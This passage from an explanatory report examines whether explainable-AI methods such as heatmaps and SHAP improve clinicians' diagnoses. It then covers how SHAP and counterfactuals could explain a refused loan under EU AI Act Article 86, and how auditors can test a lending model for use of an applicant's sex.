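Other studies found gains in accuracy, but their designs can't show that the explanations caused them. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* (2025), four doctors who weren't eye specialists diagnosed photographs of the retina, first alone and then with an AI system that overlaid attention maps on suspected lesions. Their average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%. The study didn't test the system's diagnoses without the maps, so the diagnoses alone may account for the whole gain. The AI was right 84.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every output.

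In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, then read them again with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of this improvement could have come from seeing each image a second time.

Explanations can raise clinicians' accuracy without making them better at judging the AI's advice. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 80 right. Working alone, a doctor gets 60 of those 80 right and 10 of the other 20, so her accuracy is 70%. Explanations then persuade her to adopt the AI's answer in half of the 20 disagreements where it is right and half of the 10 where it is wrong. She gains 10 correct diagnoses and loses 5, so her accuracy rises to 75%, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were less accurate than she is, the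 same persuasion would lower her accuracy.

Much of the evidence fits this example. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A review of earlier studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, is somewhat more favourable. It found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced trust in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

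*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias, which is evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a faulty model by reading its explanations. The drop in accuracy reflects the biased advice and the explanations together, so it doesn't show that the explanations made the bias more harmful.

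The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's experience. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the system gave a diagnosis with its confidence alone, similar images, heatmaps, or text written by a language model. Members of the public were more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Xu concludes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that an explanation that helps an expert can also mislead a beginner.

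Some earlier results seem to contradict this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Both results could hold if beginners follow advice more readily, because they would gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. The same paper cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of features in the individual case than with explanations based on typical examples. So the form of an explanation can affect decisions, though the direction is hard to predict.

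*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods, which include heatmaps and SHAP, were more often linked to better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile, so it doesn't settle which type of explanation hospitals should use.

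A heatmap can still give a clinician a reason to reject an output, for example by highlighting a label in the corner of an X-ray. It can also direct her attention to a lesion she missed. But a heatmap over the right part of the scan doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct, because a model can classify a harmless spot as a tumour.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Someone turned down for a loan usually wants to know what counted against her and what she could change. Suppose a bank requires a score of 50 and she gets 44. The bank uses SHAP to explain her score, comparing her with the average accepted applicant, who scores 62. The model is linear, and three features account for the 18-point gap.

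| Feature | Difference from the average accepted applicant | Contribution | Change that would raise her score to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 3 years shorter | −9 | Wait 2 years |
| Debt | £3,000 more | −6 | Repay £3,000 |
| Income | £6,000 less | −3 | Earn £12,000 more |

Credit history contributed most, but repaying debt may be the quickest way to get the loan. In this linear model, the bank can work out the last column from the other two. If a model has thresholds or interactions, the bank has to change the inputs and run it again.

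A statement such as "if you repaid £3,000, your score would be 50" is called a counterfactual explanation. It describes how the model's output would change if an input changed, which may not match what would happen in reality. Repaying the debt from savings, for example, could lower the score if the model also uses savings. The clinicians who rated SHAP plots also saw the statement "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The model's estimate would fall by that much, but the model can't establish whether treatment would lower the patient's actual risk, which is a medical question.

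In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP best of the three forms of explanation they saw. They would have preferred all three, presented in layers, with SHAP for a quick reading and counterfactuals for complicated cases. The study warns against deriving treatment steps from counterfactuals without clinically meaningful limits and careful interpretation.

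In the European Union, a refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the applicant can ask the deployer, here the bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The company that built the system doesn't have to answer her, but it has to give the bank the information needed to explain the decision. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, confirms that systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

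It is not entirely clear when she can start using this right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming that every deadline has moved.

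But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying high-risk systems are among those delayed. So is the requirement for the system's provider to give the bank instructions. If an applicant asks before December 2027, her bank may therefore object that its system isn't yet legally high-risk.

SHAP contributions could supply part of what Article 86 requires. If the comparison is stated and the units are plain, they can show the applicant which features counted most in the model's score. They can't show whether the bank refused her automatically because she scored below 50, or whether a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence. If the bank refused her under a separate rule, such as a minimum income, an accurate explanation of the score would give the wrong reason for the refusal.

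LIME's scores are harder to defend as a formal answer, because they don't add up to the result and can change from one run to the next. An attention heatmap wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't show which inputs counted against her. None of the three methods explains the bank's part in the decision. The right, as the guide describes it, doesn't require the bank to tell her what she could change.

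It is also unclear how many people would understand such an explanation. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their work schedules. Nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study didn't test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly. Few data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues could describe the score axis, so a bank shouldn't assume that its customers can.

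### Auditors checking for forbidden information

If an auditor wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex, a large score for the word "she" is a reason to investigate further. A score near zero doesn't rule out that the model uses sex, because it may infer it from a first name or an employment history. A low attention weight doesn't rule it out either, as Pruthi and colleagues showed with models they trained. Some data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues expected the tools to check automatically for societal bias, which no interpretability tool could do at the time.

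The auditor can test for this more directly by taking a large sample of applications, changing only the words that reveal the applicant's sex, and running the model on both versions. If the versions with "she" score 3 points lower on average, the auditor has measured the effect without using an attribution method. Scores for individual words can then help locate where the effect comes from. The word-change test misses any clue that the auditor didn't think to change, so she also needs to compare the results of men and women with similar finances.
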